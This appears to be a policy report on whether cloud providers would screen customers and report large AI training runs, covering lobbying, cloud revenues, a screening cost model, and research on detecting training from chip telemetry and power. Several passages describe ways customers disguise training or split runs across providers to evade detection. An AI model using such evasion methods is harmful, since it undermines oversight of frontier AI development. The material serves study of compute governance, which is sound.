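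By April 2024 Microsoft was asking Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). Microsoft had opposed broad identity checks before. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* describes how Microsoft and Google Cloud had asked Commerce to step back from the original Trump-era plan, on the grounds that they already had measures against abuse. Microsoft's opposition is compatible with its support for the checks in Smith's paper, which concerned a small number of highly capable models, whereas the proposal covered every foreign account.

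The two kinds also differ in how much they burden Microsoft. Smith described a supercomputer in Iowa that Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI, so Microsoft already knew who the customer was. Checks on ordinary foreign accounts would have slowed sign-ups across the whole business.

BSA's position differs more from Microsoft's on reporting. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, wanted the customer to report and the provider only to check, which is a lighter role for the provider than Microsoft had suggested nine months earlier. But BSA represents 39 companies, so its position need not match Microsoft's on every point. BSA did agree that KYC could play "an important role" in overseeing AI if governments aimed it at the most capable models.

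Some observers had doubted Microsoft's motives from the start. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported fears of regulatory capture. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* noted that licensing could shield established companies from competition, since few could match Microsoft's nearly 350 specialists in AI governance. Smith expected developers to be able to choose among several licensed clouds, and would have let them run their own data centers if they met the same standards. Even so, a rule that sends developers to licensed data centers could bring business to Microsoft, which already runs large ones.

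### Do compliance costs protect large providers?

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can bear its fixed costs more easily than their rivals. If an identity-checking system costs any provider $1 million to set up, a web host with 2,000 customers pays $500 per customer, while a cloud with five million pays 20 cents. The host must raise its prices or earn less, and a newcomer must find the $1 million before it has any customers. A large provider can therefore gain business even though its own costs have risen.

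The comments support the first half of this argument, that small firms would suffer more. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought that large companies might eventually manage to comply, at great expense, but that firms without lawyers and spare engineers would run a much greater legal risk. It also believed that Commerce had counted the wrong businesses. The census category that best fitted the rule had more than 17,000 companies, while Commerce's upper estimate was 1,837. Voci called the checks prohibitively expensive for small firms and new entrants, and the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA, also singled out small and medium-sized firms. But the evidence is thin, because the filings by BSA, CCIA, the Chamber and the coalition contain only one figure for a small provider's own costs, the $1 million estimate.

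Large providers showed little sign of welcoming the rule. Amazon and Microsoft criticized it, and the Chamber asked for requirements that varied with a company's size, which would have reduced any advantage for its biggest members. Extra costs help a large company only if its competitors have to pay them too, and foreign clouds would not have had to. The largest American providers probably also had the most foreign business to lose.

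One of BSA's requests might have favored large cloud providers. BSA wanted providers to qualify for the exemption by meeting existing standards, such as international cybersecurity certifications, without a formal application. Large providers generally hold such certifications already, while a small host might have to pay for an audit first. BSA said it wanted to save Commerce work, and a clear standard would also have helped small firms decide whether to pursue the exemption.

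The small firms in this debate are mostly web hosts and similar businesses with many customers who each pay little. A neocloud has a few large customers, so it could check each one by hand. Even $1 million in checking costs would be trivial compared with a contract like Microsoft's with Nebius, so a neocloud has less reason to worry about that cost than about having to turn a customer away.

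## How much money is at stake, and when does screening pay?

A provider that refuses a customer gives up the profit on that contract. Cloud computing has become so profitable that this loss is often much larger than the cost of checking a passport or a company register. Whether screening pays depends on the risk of getting caught, the size of the penalty, and how easily the provider can rent the same chips to someone else.

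### What providers earn from the cloud

Oracle's latest quarter ended in August 2026, and those of the other three hyperscalers ended in September. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, including wear on the machines, but before interest and tax. Backlog is the value of signed contracts that a provider has yet to fulfill.

| Company | Cloud revenue in the quarter | Growth over a year | Operating margin | Backlog |
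|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Amazon Web Services) | $46.0 billion | 39% | 39% | $578 billion |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | Not published | $677 billion |
| Google (Google Cloud) | $30.7 billion | 103% | 36% | $568 billion |
| Oracle (cloud infrastructure) | $7.4 billion | 121% | Not published | $664 billion |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) brought in 23% of Amazon's sales but 63% of its operating profit (Amazon, 2026). The backlog figure comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call (鲍, 2026).

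The other rows are less clear-cut. Microsoft's backlog, from its *FY27 Q1*, covers everything it has contracted to sell to businesses, including office software. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives Azure's revenue, but Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit. The division that contains both Azure and Microsoft 365 earned $40.6 billion on revenue of $76.8 billion, a margin of 53%, according to 杨's *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (2026). Software probably accounts for much of that profit, so these figures are a poor guide to what Microsoft makes from renting out chips.

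The figure for Google Cloud's margin comes from Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. The backlog figure is for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in the company's quarterly filing that the backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Some of Google Cloud's growth came from selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, rather than renting them out. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reported that these sales were "a meaningful contributor".

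Oracle's backlog is about 90 times its quarterly revenue from cloud infrastructure, and nearly half of that backlog comes from a single contract with OpenAI, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云基础设施业务激增121%，驱动业绩超预期* (2026). The revenue figure comes from *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's account of Oracle's September earnings call. Orders from other customers have more than doubled in a year, but Oracle also has $125 billion of debt and less cash than Amazon or Google. Losing OpenAI would leave Oracle paying for data centers it had built largely for OpenAI. Oracle belongs with the hyperscalers by size, but its dependence on one customer is closer to a neocloud's.

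CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, disclosed in its March 2025 prospectus that Microsoft accounted for 62% of its 2024 revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave had revenue of about $1.4 billion, more than double the year before, and a backlog of $55.6 billion. Its operating margin was about 4% because it was spending heavily to expand.

None of the four hyperscalers publishes the share of its cloud revenue that comes from foreign or Chinese customers. The nearest figure is from Brad Smith, who told a congressional committee in June 2024 that China brought in about 1.5% of Microsoft's total revenue. That includes Windows and Office, and it may miss Chinese companies that rent through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. If AWS earned the same share from Chinese customers, that would be about $2.8 billion a year at its current rate of sales. Amazon could lose that without serious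 harm, but the manager responsible for one of those contracts might still try hard to keep it.

### Working out whether to screen

Suppose a provider can either accept a customer without asking questions, or check first and refuse anyone the law prohibits it from serving. Its decision depends on five quantities:

- *m* is the profit the provider would make from the customer.
- *q* is the chance that the customer is prohibited.
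- *d* is the chance that the authorities catch the provider if it serves a prohibited customer.
- *F* is what the provider loses if they do.
- *c* is the cost of checking, including the profit from honest customers who leave because of it.

A provider that accepts everyone makes *m* on each customer but must expect to lose *qdF* on average, so its expected profit is *m* − *qdF*. A provider with perfect checks makes *m* only on the permitted customers and also pays for the checks, so its expected profit is (1 − *q*)*m* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from screening:

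*q*(*dF* − *m*) − *c*

Screening therefore pays when *q*(*dF* − *m*) exceeds *c*. The term in brackets is the expected penalty for serving a prohibited customer minus the profit from doing so. If the profit is larger, screening loses money however cheap the check is, because the provider has no commercial reason to act on the result.

In this invented example, a customer is worth $20 million in profit. There is a 5% chance that the customer is prohibited and a 20% chance that the authorities would find out. Checking costs $200,000.

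| Loss if caught | Expected penalty | Gain before the cost of checks | Gain after the cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $60 million | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| $120 million | $24 million | $200,000 | Zero |
| $50 million | $10 million | −$500,000 | −$700,000 |

The provider breaks even when getting caught would cost it $120 million. If the checks were free, the break-even loss would fall only to $100 million, so cheaper identity checks do little to affect a provider's decision about a customer this size. A higher chance of detection has a much larger effect, since doubling *d* to 40% would halve the break-even loss to $60 million.

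For small accounts, whether screening pays depends mostly on the cost of each check. Suppose an account earns $500 in profit, one in 1,000 such customers is prohibited, and a provider that serves a prohibited customer has a 1% chance of getting caught and losing $300,000. The expected penalty for serving that customer is $3,000, six times the profit, but because prohibited customers are rare, screening gains only $2.50 per account before the cost of the check. At $39 each, the Commerce Department's estimate, checks would lose money. An automated check costing $1 would pay if it drove away fewer than about one honest customer in 300.

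Lost customers matter for large accounts too. In the $20 million example, if the checks put off 1% of honest customers, the provider would lose about $190,000 per customer screened, nearly all of the $200,000 allowed for checking. A provider would therefore have much more reason to make its checks quick and discreet than to make them cheap.

A provider would also have reason to check some customers more closely than others. With a potential loss of $300 million, screening a $20 million customer pays only if the chance that the customer is prohibited exceeds 0.5%. The provider might reasonably skip detailed checks on a well-known university but investigate a new company with hidden owners. Cloud companies asked for roughly this approach in their comments on the 2024 rule, though they would have chosen the risk estimates themselves.

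If real checks caught only 60% of prohibited customers, the $1.8 million gain would fall to $1 million, but screening would still pay. Delay also weakens the incentive. If the provider discounts future money at 10% a year, a $300 million loss that arrives five years later is worth about $186 million today, and the gain from screening drops to under $700,000.

Under the knowledge standard, checking a customer can itself increase the provider's legal risk. A provider that never asked who owned its customer has a better defense than one that asked, got a worrying answer and signed the contract anyway. The authorities are less likely to prove a violation if the provider never asked, which reduces the value of screening. Export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the authorities would still have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

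The formula does not apply directly to training-run reports, because a provider can report a customer and continue to serve it.

### How a shortage of chips changes the result

So far the example has assumed that nobody else wants the chips. If other customers are waiting, the provider can refuse one and rent to the next. Call the profit from the replacement *r*. Refusing a prohibited customer then costs only *m* − *r*, and the gain from screening becomes:

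*q*(*dF* − (*m* − *r*)) − *c*

If the replacement customer is permitted and yields $18 million, the provider gives up only $2 million by refusing the original one. Even if getting caught would cost only $50 million, screening gains the provider $400,000 before costs and $200,000 after them. Screening now breaks even when getting caught would cost $30 million, down from $120 million. Losing honest customers who are annoyed by the checks also costs less, because the provider can replace them too.

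Capacity was still short in autumn 2026. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up". Oracle's prices are better evidence, because executives have an obvious reason to describe demand this way. According to 龙, every chip whose contract expired in the quarter went to the same or another customer for 20% more than before, though most of the chips were at least four years old. Oracle also said that 97.9% of its AI chips were in use.

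At those prices, a provider that discovered partway through an old contract that its customer had a prohibited owner could make more money by cutting the customer off and renting the chips to someone else, provided it found a replacement quickly. At a 40% margin, $20 million in profit implies $50 million in revenue. If that is a year's revenue, a provider whose chips sat idle for two weeks would lose nearly $2 million in revenue and still pay most of the running costs. A provider might find new customers for a few hundred chips in that time, but Oracle could hardly do so for the capacity it has promised to OpenAI.

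Refusing a customer would cost a provider much more during a glut of chips. In the long run, a provider that expects fewer customers can buy fewer chips, so the accounting profit of $20 million is a sensible starting point for estimating the loss. But once the provider owns the chips, leaving them idle saves little beyond electricity, so refusing the customer would sacrifice most of the $50 million in revenue. If the loss came to $40 million, screening would pay only if the penalty for getting caught exceeded $220 million. That is more than seven times the break-even point in the shortage example, with the same customer and the same chance of detection.

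The companies are spending enough to make a glut of computing capacity possible. Alphabet expects its capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, Gerut reported. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to 鲍. If demand grows more slowly than they expect, they will need to find customers for expensive chips. Amazon also spent $42.4 billion more cash than it brought in over the year to September, so empty data centers would come at a bad time.

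Financial ties between companies could add to the pressure. Rijo found that Google had promised $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. If those companies' tenants stopped paying, Google might have to cover some of the bills. In a glut, Google would therefore have a financial reason to want those buildings full, even where another company was responsible for screening.

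Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter without having to raise more money to fulfill them, because customers paid in advance or brought their own hardware. These arrangements remove one of the provider's few existing commercial reasons to investigate a customer, which is the risk that it won't pay. Turning the customer away would also mean losing a source of funding.

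A provider that screens carefully in 2026 may be doing so as much because its data centers are full as because of the law. Its current behavior is therefore weak evidence of how carefully it would screen if it had thousands of idle chips.

### What a fine can deter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps civil fines for breaking US export rules at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The 2024 proposal would have set a similar cap. If a large AI contract is worth *V* and the margin is 40%, a provider that serves a prohibited customer makes 0.4*V* and risks a fine of up to 2*V*. The maximum expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of detection is above 20%. At the actual margins of AWS and Google Cloud, the threshold would be about 19% and 18%, respectively.

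The required chance of detection falls as demand for the chips rises. In the shortage example, the provider gives up only 4% of the contract's value by refusing the customer, so a 2% chance of detection is enough. In the glut example, it gives up 80%, so the chance has to be at least 40%. These figures ignore the cost of checking, which would raise them slightly.

They also assume the largest possible fine, and actual fines can be much smaller. In 2023, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for sending more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The fine was about 27% of the value of the sales, far below the maximum of twice their value. BIS estimated that it was still more than double Seagate's profit on the sales, so a fine of that size could deter another company with similarly thin margins. But a cloud provider with a 40% margin would keep about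 a third of its profit after paying 27% of its contract in fines, so it would still make money even if it was certain to get caught.

Fines are only part of what a provider could lose. Willful violations are also crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so an executive may refuse a contract that would be profitable for the company even after a fine. The government can take away a provider's export privileges, which could stop the company from sending advanced chips to its own data centers abroad.

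Government contracts may be at risk too. Oracle recently signed a Pentagon software contract worth up to $7 billion over ten years, according to CBINEWS. If getting caught carried a one-in-ten chance of losing such a contract, a provider with a 40% margin would face an additional expected loss of $280 million, more than enough to make screening pay in the original $20 million example. The threat might not be entirely credible, though, because the government would have to find another supplier for software its armed forces use.

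A hyperscaler therefore has more to lose from a violation than one contract, because it also has other customers, government work and a reputation to protect. It can also afford to turn a customer away. AWS, for example, makes $20 million in operating profit about every two and a half hours. But a hyperscaler still won't screen carefully if its sales staff earn bonuses for signing customers and somebody else pays for violations.

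A large fine can deter a neocloud only so much, because the owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose losing one customer would wipe out 60% of the company's value. Even if getting caught serving that customer would destroy the company, refusing the customer would make financial sense only if the chance of detection exceeded 60%. A larger fine would not change that threshold. Customers this important are usually well-known companies, but the example shows why a neocloud may be slow to investigate doubts about the owner of its largest account.

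### Why a provider may not want to screen alone

Screening also becomes more expensive when competitors don't do it. Suppose getting caught would cost the provider $150 million, the other figures are the same as in the original example, and there is no queue for the chips. The gain from refusing prohibited customers averages $500,000 per customer screened. If 3% of honest customers leave for a competitor that doesn't screen, the provider loses about $570,000, and screening does not pay.

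If every American provider has to run the same checks, honest customers can avoid them only by going to a foreign cloud, and perhaps 0.5% do. The loss from customers leaving falls to $95,000. Even with $10,000 of administrative costs, the provider gains almost $400,000 from screening. An industry-wide rule can therefore turn screening from unprofitable to profitable without raising the fine.

Screening by one provider would also do little to keep chips from prohibited customers, who could rent from another. Suppose ten providers each have 95 permitted and five prohibited customers. If nine start screening and all 45 of their prohibited customers move to the tenth, the prohibited share of its customers rises from 5% to about a third.

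If the expected penalty is larger than the profit, the tenth provider now has about seven times as much reason to screen each customer, and investigators may find it easier to decide where to look. Screening could then spread without a rule that requires it. If the expected penalty is smaller, the provider has gained 45 customers that it has no commercial reason to refuse.

A chip shortage limits this movement, because the tenth provider needs spare chips to serve the new customers, and at Oracle's rate of use it would have almost none. Honest customers who dislike the checks would also struggle to find an alternative, so screening alone costs a provider less while its competitors are full.

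The number of alternatives is growing, however. Google used to offer its TPUs only through its own cloud. It now sells TPU systems to customers for their own data centers and is making them available through other providers, including Oracle and Crux AI, as Haranas reported. Each additional provider will decide for itself which customers to check. A rule could hold American companies to a common standard. How many customers they then lost to foreign clouds would depend on whether those clouds could get enough advanced chips.

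## What can a provider see of what a customer is training?

A provider can report a training run only if it can recognize one. Its records show how much computing a customer uses, but little about what the computing is for.

### What a provider knows

Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews to work out what cloud companies knew about their customers in 2024.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
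|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | It doesn't need to |

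The interviews covered six providers, large and small. They suggested that providers often already study power, traffic and chip activity to tune their services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's claim that providers cannot monitor what customers run may therefore fit web hosts better than companies with large AI clusters.

A frontier training run in 2024 would have stood out in these records. Heim and colleagues expected it to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular bursts of data between them and little traffic to the outside internet. The provider also lays out the network, so it knows which machines can work on the same job.

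The provider knows less about who is behind the account, since cloud companies rarely ask who owns a business customer. It also can't normally see the training data or the purpose of the model. A model for designing drugs and a model for finding software vulnerabilities could produce the same bill and the same power readings. The 2024 proposal covered only models that might help with hacking and related abuse, and a provider can't identify those models by counting chips.

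A provider sees even less when its customer is a reseller. It sees the reseller's total usage, which may combine that of hundreds of customers. Network traffic might show that 20,000 of the reseller's chips are working together, but not which customer is using them.

### Estimating the size of a run

A provider can estimate the size of a training run with one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × hours × peak FLOP per hour × utilization (the share of peak speed achieved)

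An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, or about 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. At 40% utilization, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, which is roughly 32,500 chips for 90 days or 8,000 for a year.

Heim and colleagues' example of 60,000 chips running for 90 days comes to about 130 million chip-hours, almost twice the earlier estimate. Their lower utilization of 34% explains only part of the difference, since it would raise the earlier estimate to just 83 million. The rest implies that each chip has a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations a second, so the example probably overstates the number of chips needed by more than half.

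The provider knows exactly how many chips the customer uses and for how many hours, but it has to estimate utilization. It can read counters on the chips if it has access to them, or infer activity from power draw, although power does not rise in proportion to computing. It also may not know the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a customer using 8-bit numbers could reach the threshold in about half the time at the same utilization.

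Billing records can still rule out almost every customer. At 100% utilization, which is impossible in practice, 10^26 FLOP would take 28 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers and 14 million with 8-bit ones. A customer that has used fewer than 14 million H100-hours therefore cannot have crossed the threshold on that provider's chips. Using 14 million H100-hours would take about 1,600 chips running for a year, far more than most customers will ever rent.

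For the few customers above that level, the total is only an upper limit on the size of any one run. They could have used the same chips to train ten smaller models or to answer questions from the public with a finished model (inference).

### What one reportable run is worth

The price of those 70 million chip-hours depends on how the customer rents them. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the market rate for an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November. One-year contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

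List prices are higher. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an H100 at $4.50 on demand. Before an update due in October, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $5.19 for chips reserved in advance in its US regions. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated that month, reports that that price had risen to $5.97.

| How the customer rents | Price per H100-hour | Cost of 70 million hours |
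|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, April 2026 | $2.10 to $2.70 | $147 million to $189 million |
| Market rate, November 2026 | $2.95 | $207 million |
| On demand from Nebius | $4.50 | $315 million |
| Reserved in advance from Amazon, October 2026 | $5.97 | $418 million |

A customer this large would negotiate, so the cheaper rows are more realistic. Smaller customers may also pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed H100 rentals at neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, though the two figures come from different samples. Newer chips can cost more for the same work. A B200 has a little over twice the H100's peak speed but rented for $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, the run would cost almost $300 million on B200s.

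A run that just reaches the threshold therefore brings in roughly $200 million in revenue. At a 40% margin, that is $80 million in profit, which AWS makes in about ten hours. For a neocloud the size of CoreWeave in late 2025, $200 million is about a seventh of quarterly revenue. The whole account is probably worth more, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for running the finished model.

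### Telling training from other work

A provider can look for patterns in chip activity to tell whether a large customer is training a model. Training repeats a cycle of processing data, calculating how to adjust the model, and updating its parameters, while inference needs only the processing. Training takes about three times as much computing as inference for the same amount of text.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could distinguish training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time. On types of chip absent from its training data, it was at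 least 99.4% accurate.

They then spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the classifier to catch it. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises, which they had designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The classifier still caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips together. Since a frontier run needs thousands of chips, the low detection rates matter less for reporting than they appear to. However, the largest test used only eight chips.

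False alarms may worry a provider more than missed runs. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of readings from work that was not training, so a provider that tested 1,000 such customers once would wrongly flag about 30 of them. Repeating the test would remove random mistakes, but a lawful job that resembles training could be flagged every time. The provider would do better to check billing records first and test only the customers with enough chips for a large run. If there were 20 of those, it could expect less than one false alarm each time it tested them all.

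The provider can also choose the confidence threshold at which the classifier raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expected a regulator to prefer a low threshold, which catches more, and a provider to prefer a high one, which flags fewer legitimate customers. A provider could therefore run an accurate classifier and still miss training it would rather not find.

Their method relies on readings that the customer hasn't tampered with. An ordinary cloud customer controls its own programs but not the system underneath, so the provider can usually trust what the chip reports. A customer that rents bare machines may control that system too. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a current probe around a chip's power cables. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with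 97% accuracy, including on AI models that were not in their classifier's training data.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training. Their improved detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when its training data had no examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The detector caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power when the model updates raised this to at least 98%. This kind of training adapts an existing model, so it would be a poor way to build a frontier model from scratch. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. All these results come from a single H200 chip.

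A single power meter for a whole building might be enough to detect training, without the expense of a probe on every chip. In large-scale training, power use rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar to follow this cycle even as it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute readings.

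Only one of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried worked well. It varied the amount of work in each cycle. In its strongest form, it hid 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. It also needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. On a $207 million run, that would add about $190 million to the bill, and the extra chip-hours would make the customer look even larger in the billing records. The 93% figure comes from a very small model and may differ at frontier scale.

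The researchers had to simulate the building's power use because real measurements are proprietary. Cloud companies own that data, so they could test the method far better than outside researchers can. They would also need to account for lawful work with a similar power pattern, such as running a model over a large batch of documents. In a shared building, they would need separate meters to tell which customer was responsible.

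*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a system in which the customer declares what it will run, the inspector records the chip's current during that work, and the system flags anything that looks different. This resembles BSA's proposal that customers report and providers check. On one chip, the system caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, usually within three seconds.

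The method depends on a complete and honest recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm sounded 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A customer that secretly trained a model during the recording could make later training look normal and avoid setting off the alarm. Cloud customers also change their software often, so the provider would have to keep making new recordings. Even with a good recording, the system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour, so the provider would have to check a sample or wait until many chips raised the alarm.

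Changes in AI may also make classification harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may fade. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and learns from the good ones, so much of the computing for training is inference. A classifier might count only the computing that updates the model and so underestimate the size of the training run.

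None of these four experiments involved a real cluster of thousands of chips with paying customers. They make it plausible that a provider could recognize a large training run without reading the customer's data, but they don't show how often it would wrongly flag customers in normal business.

### Splitting a run

A reporting threshold applies to a whole training run, but each provider sees only its own part. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among three clouds, each provides about 23 million H100-hours, and none sees a run above the threshold. Splitting work among several accounts at one provider has a similar effect if the provider does not link them, though shared payment details or traffic between the accounts may reveal the connection.

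Newer training methods make it more practical to split a training run between providers because they need less traffic between chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model that developers trained over the internet, exchanging updates only once every 38 minutes. A provider might still notice regular transfers to another data center, but it would struggle to interpret them without information from the other provider.

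Providers could track how fast a customer computes as well as its total compute. Heim and colleagues suggested this to catch developers that train part of a model on one cloud and then move to another. A customer with enough chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in six months would be flagged in the first week, even if it planned to leave after two months. But to catch a run split across three providers at once, each provider would have to set its alert at a third of that speed, which would also flag more lawful customers.

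Sharing information would work better, but providers have little reason to do it, partly because they would have to tell competitors about their largest customers. Egan and Heim thought the government would need to explain what antitrust law allowed. Under a knowledge standard, which requires providers to report only what they know, a provider that sees only a third of a run may have no duty to report it, and asking about the rest could create that duty.

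Splitting a training run hides its size much better than it hides the customer. A third of a $207 million run is still worth $69 million, so the provider's sales team will know who is paying, or at least which company signed the contract.

### The commercial cost of looking

Cloud companies sell confidentiality, and their terms generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission unless doing so is necessary to keep the service running or required by law. A provider that monitored customers more closely might lose some customers that had done nothing wrong. We found no study measuring how many would leave, but losing even a few could be expensive. If monitoring made an $80 million customer one percentage point more likely to leave, the expected loss would be $800,000, probably far more than the cost of checking that customer's chip readings.

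AI developers have a particular reason to worry, because some of their suppliers are also competitors. SpaceX, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while training its own models. A rival would be interested in readings that show when a training run starts, how large it is and how often it fails, even if those readings revealed no code or data.

How much a provider would learn depends on what it measures. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, data or model settings. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and even its weights, though such attacks generally need much more detailed measurements than once-a-second readings. Taking detailed measurements can also slow the customer's work. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier monitoring system that read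 detailed counters and made jobs take at least 13 times as long, which no paying customer would accept.

The easiest check for a provider is to estimate a customer's total computation from its billing records. This requires no new data, so customers lose no confidentiality unless the provider shares the result. Using a classifier is somewhat more intrusive, but a provider could limit this by running it only on customers who use more than a certain number of chips and deleting the readings afterwards.

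Confidential computing might allow more detailed checks. It uses a protected area inside a chip that hides code and data from the provider but can produce a signed statement about them. In principle, a customer could prove that it had stayed below the threshold, or had not used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. The H100 already has such an area, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested these proofs in commercial use, and that checking the amount of computing used in training was one of the less developed applications.

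Such proofs would reassure a developer worried about its trade secrets, so they could lower the commercial cost of monitoring. They wouldn't reassure a developer that didn't want the government to know about its training run at all. Customers also buy confidential computing to stop the provider from seeing their work, so a provider that required it for large contracts would have to explain why a product sold for privacy was now being used to inspect them.

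### Acting on someone else's evidence

A provider may learn about a problem from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee of the customer. It can then compare the contract with the chip-hours used, check which machines exchanged data, and ask the customer to explain, all without opening any of the customer's files. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it can close the account. Heim and colleagues considered this highly feasible because providers already do it for other reasons. They thought a provider could not block one model and leave the rest of the account open without seeing the customer's code or data.

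Outside evidence also changes the provider's incentives, because a provider that does nothing is much more likely to get caught once a regulator has the customer's name. It may then act within days on records it had held for months, so a quick response is poor evidence that it was monitoring the customer beforehand.

By then, the provider can reconstruct the customer's activity only from the records it kept. It needs billing records for its accounts but has little commercial reason to store second-by-second power readings for long. A year later, it might be able to show that a customer used 70 million chip-hours but not whether they were for training.

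## Would a cloud provider report its largest AI customers?

Screening the companies that train the largest models is of little use, because their cloud providers already know who they are. A provider could still tell the government what such a customer is training. The main risks to the provider would be losing the customer's goodwill and what the government might do with the information.

### What the clouds have at stake

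Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI. In the quarter to September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). It brought in $24.1 billion over the full year to June, including payments under a revenue-sharing deal (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of that year. One estimate is that OpenAI supplies about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*).

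Oracle's exposure comes mainly from one contract with OpenAI, worth $300 billion over five years, as Scott (2026) reported in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*. That averages $60 billion a year, about twice what Oracle's whole cloud infrastructure business earns at its current rate. Oracle raised $20 billion in November and then said it had all the funding it needed for the contract, according to Dina (2026) in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. It has therefore committed to the costs before most of the revenue arrives.

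Anthropic spreads its spending more widely. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS over the ten years to April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is $11 billion a year, or about 6% of AWS's current annualized revenue. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, and Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic lists on the stock market. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), which reviews the contracts Anthropic published before the listing, reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

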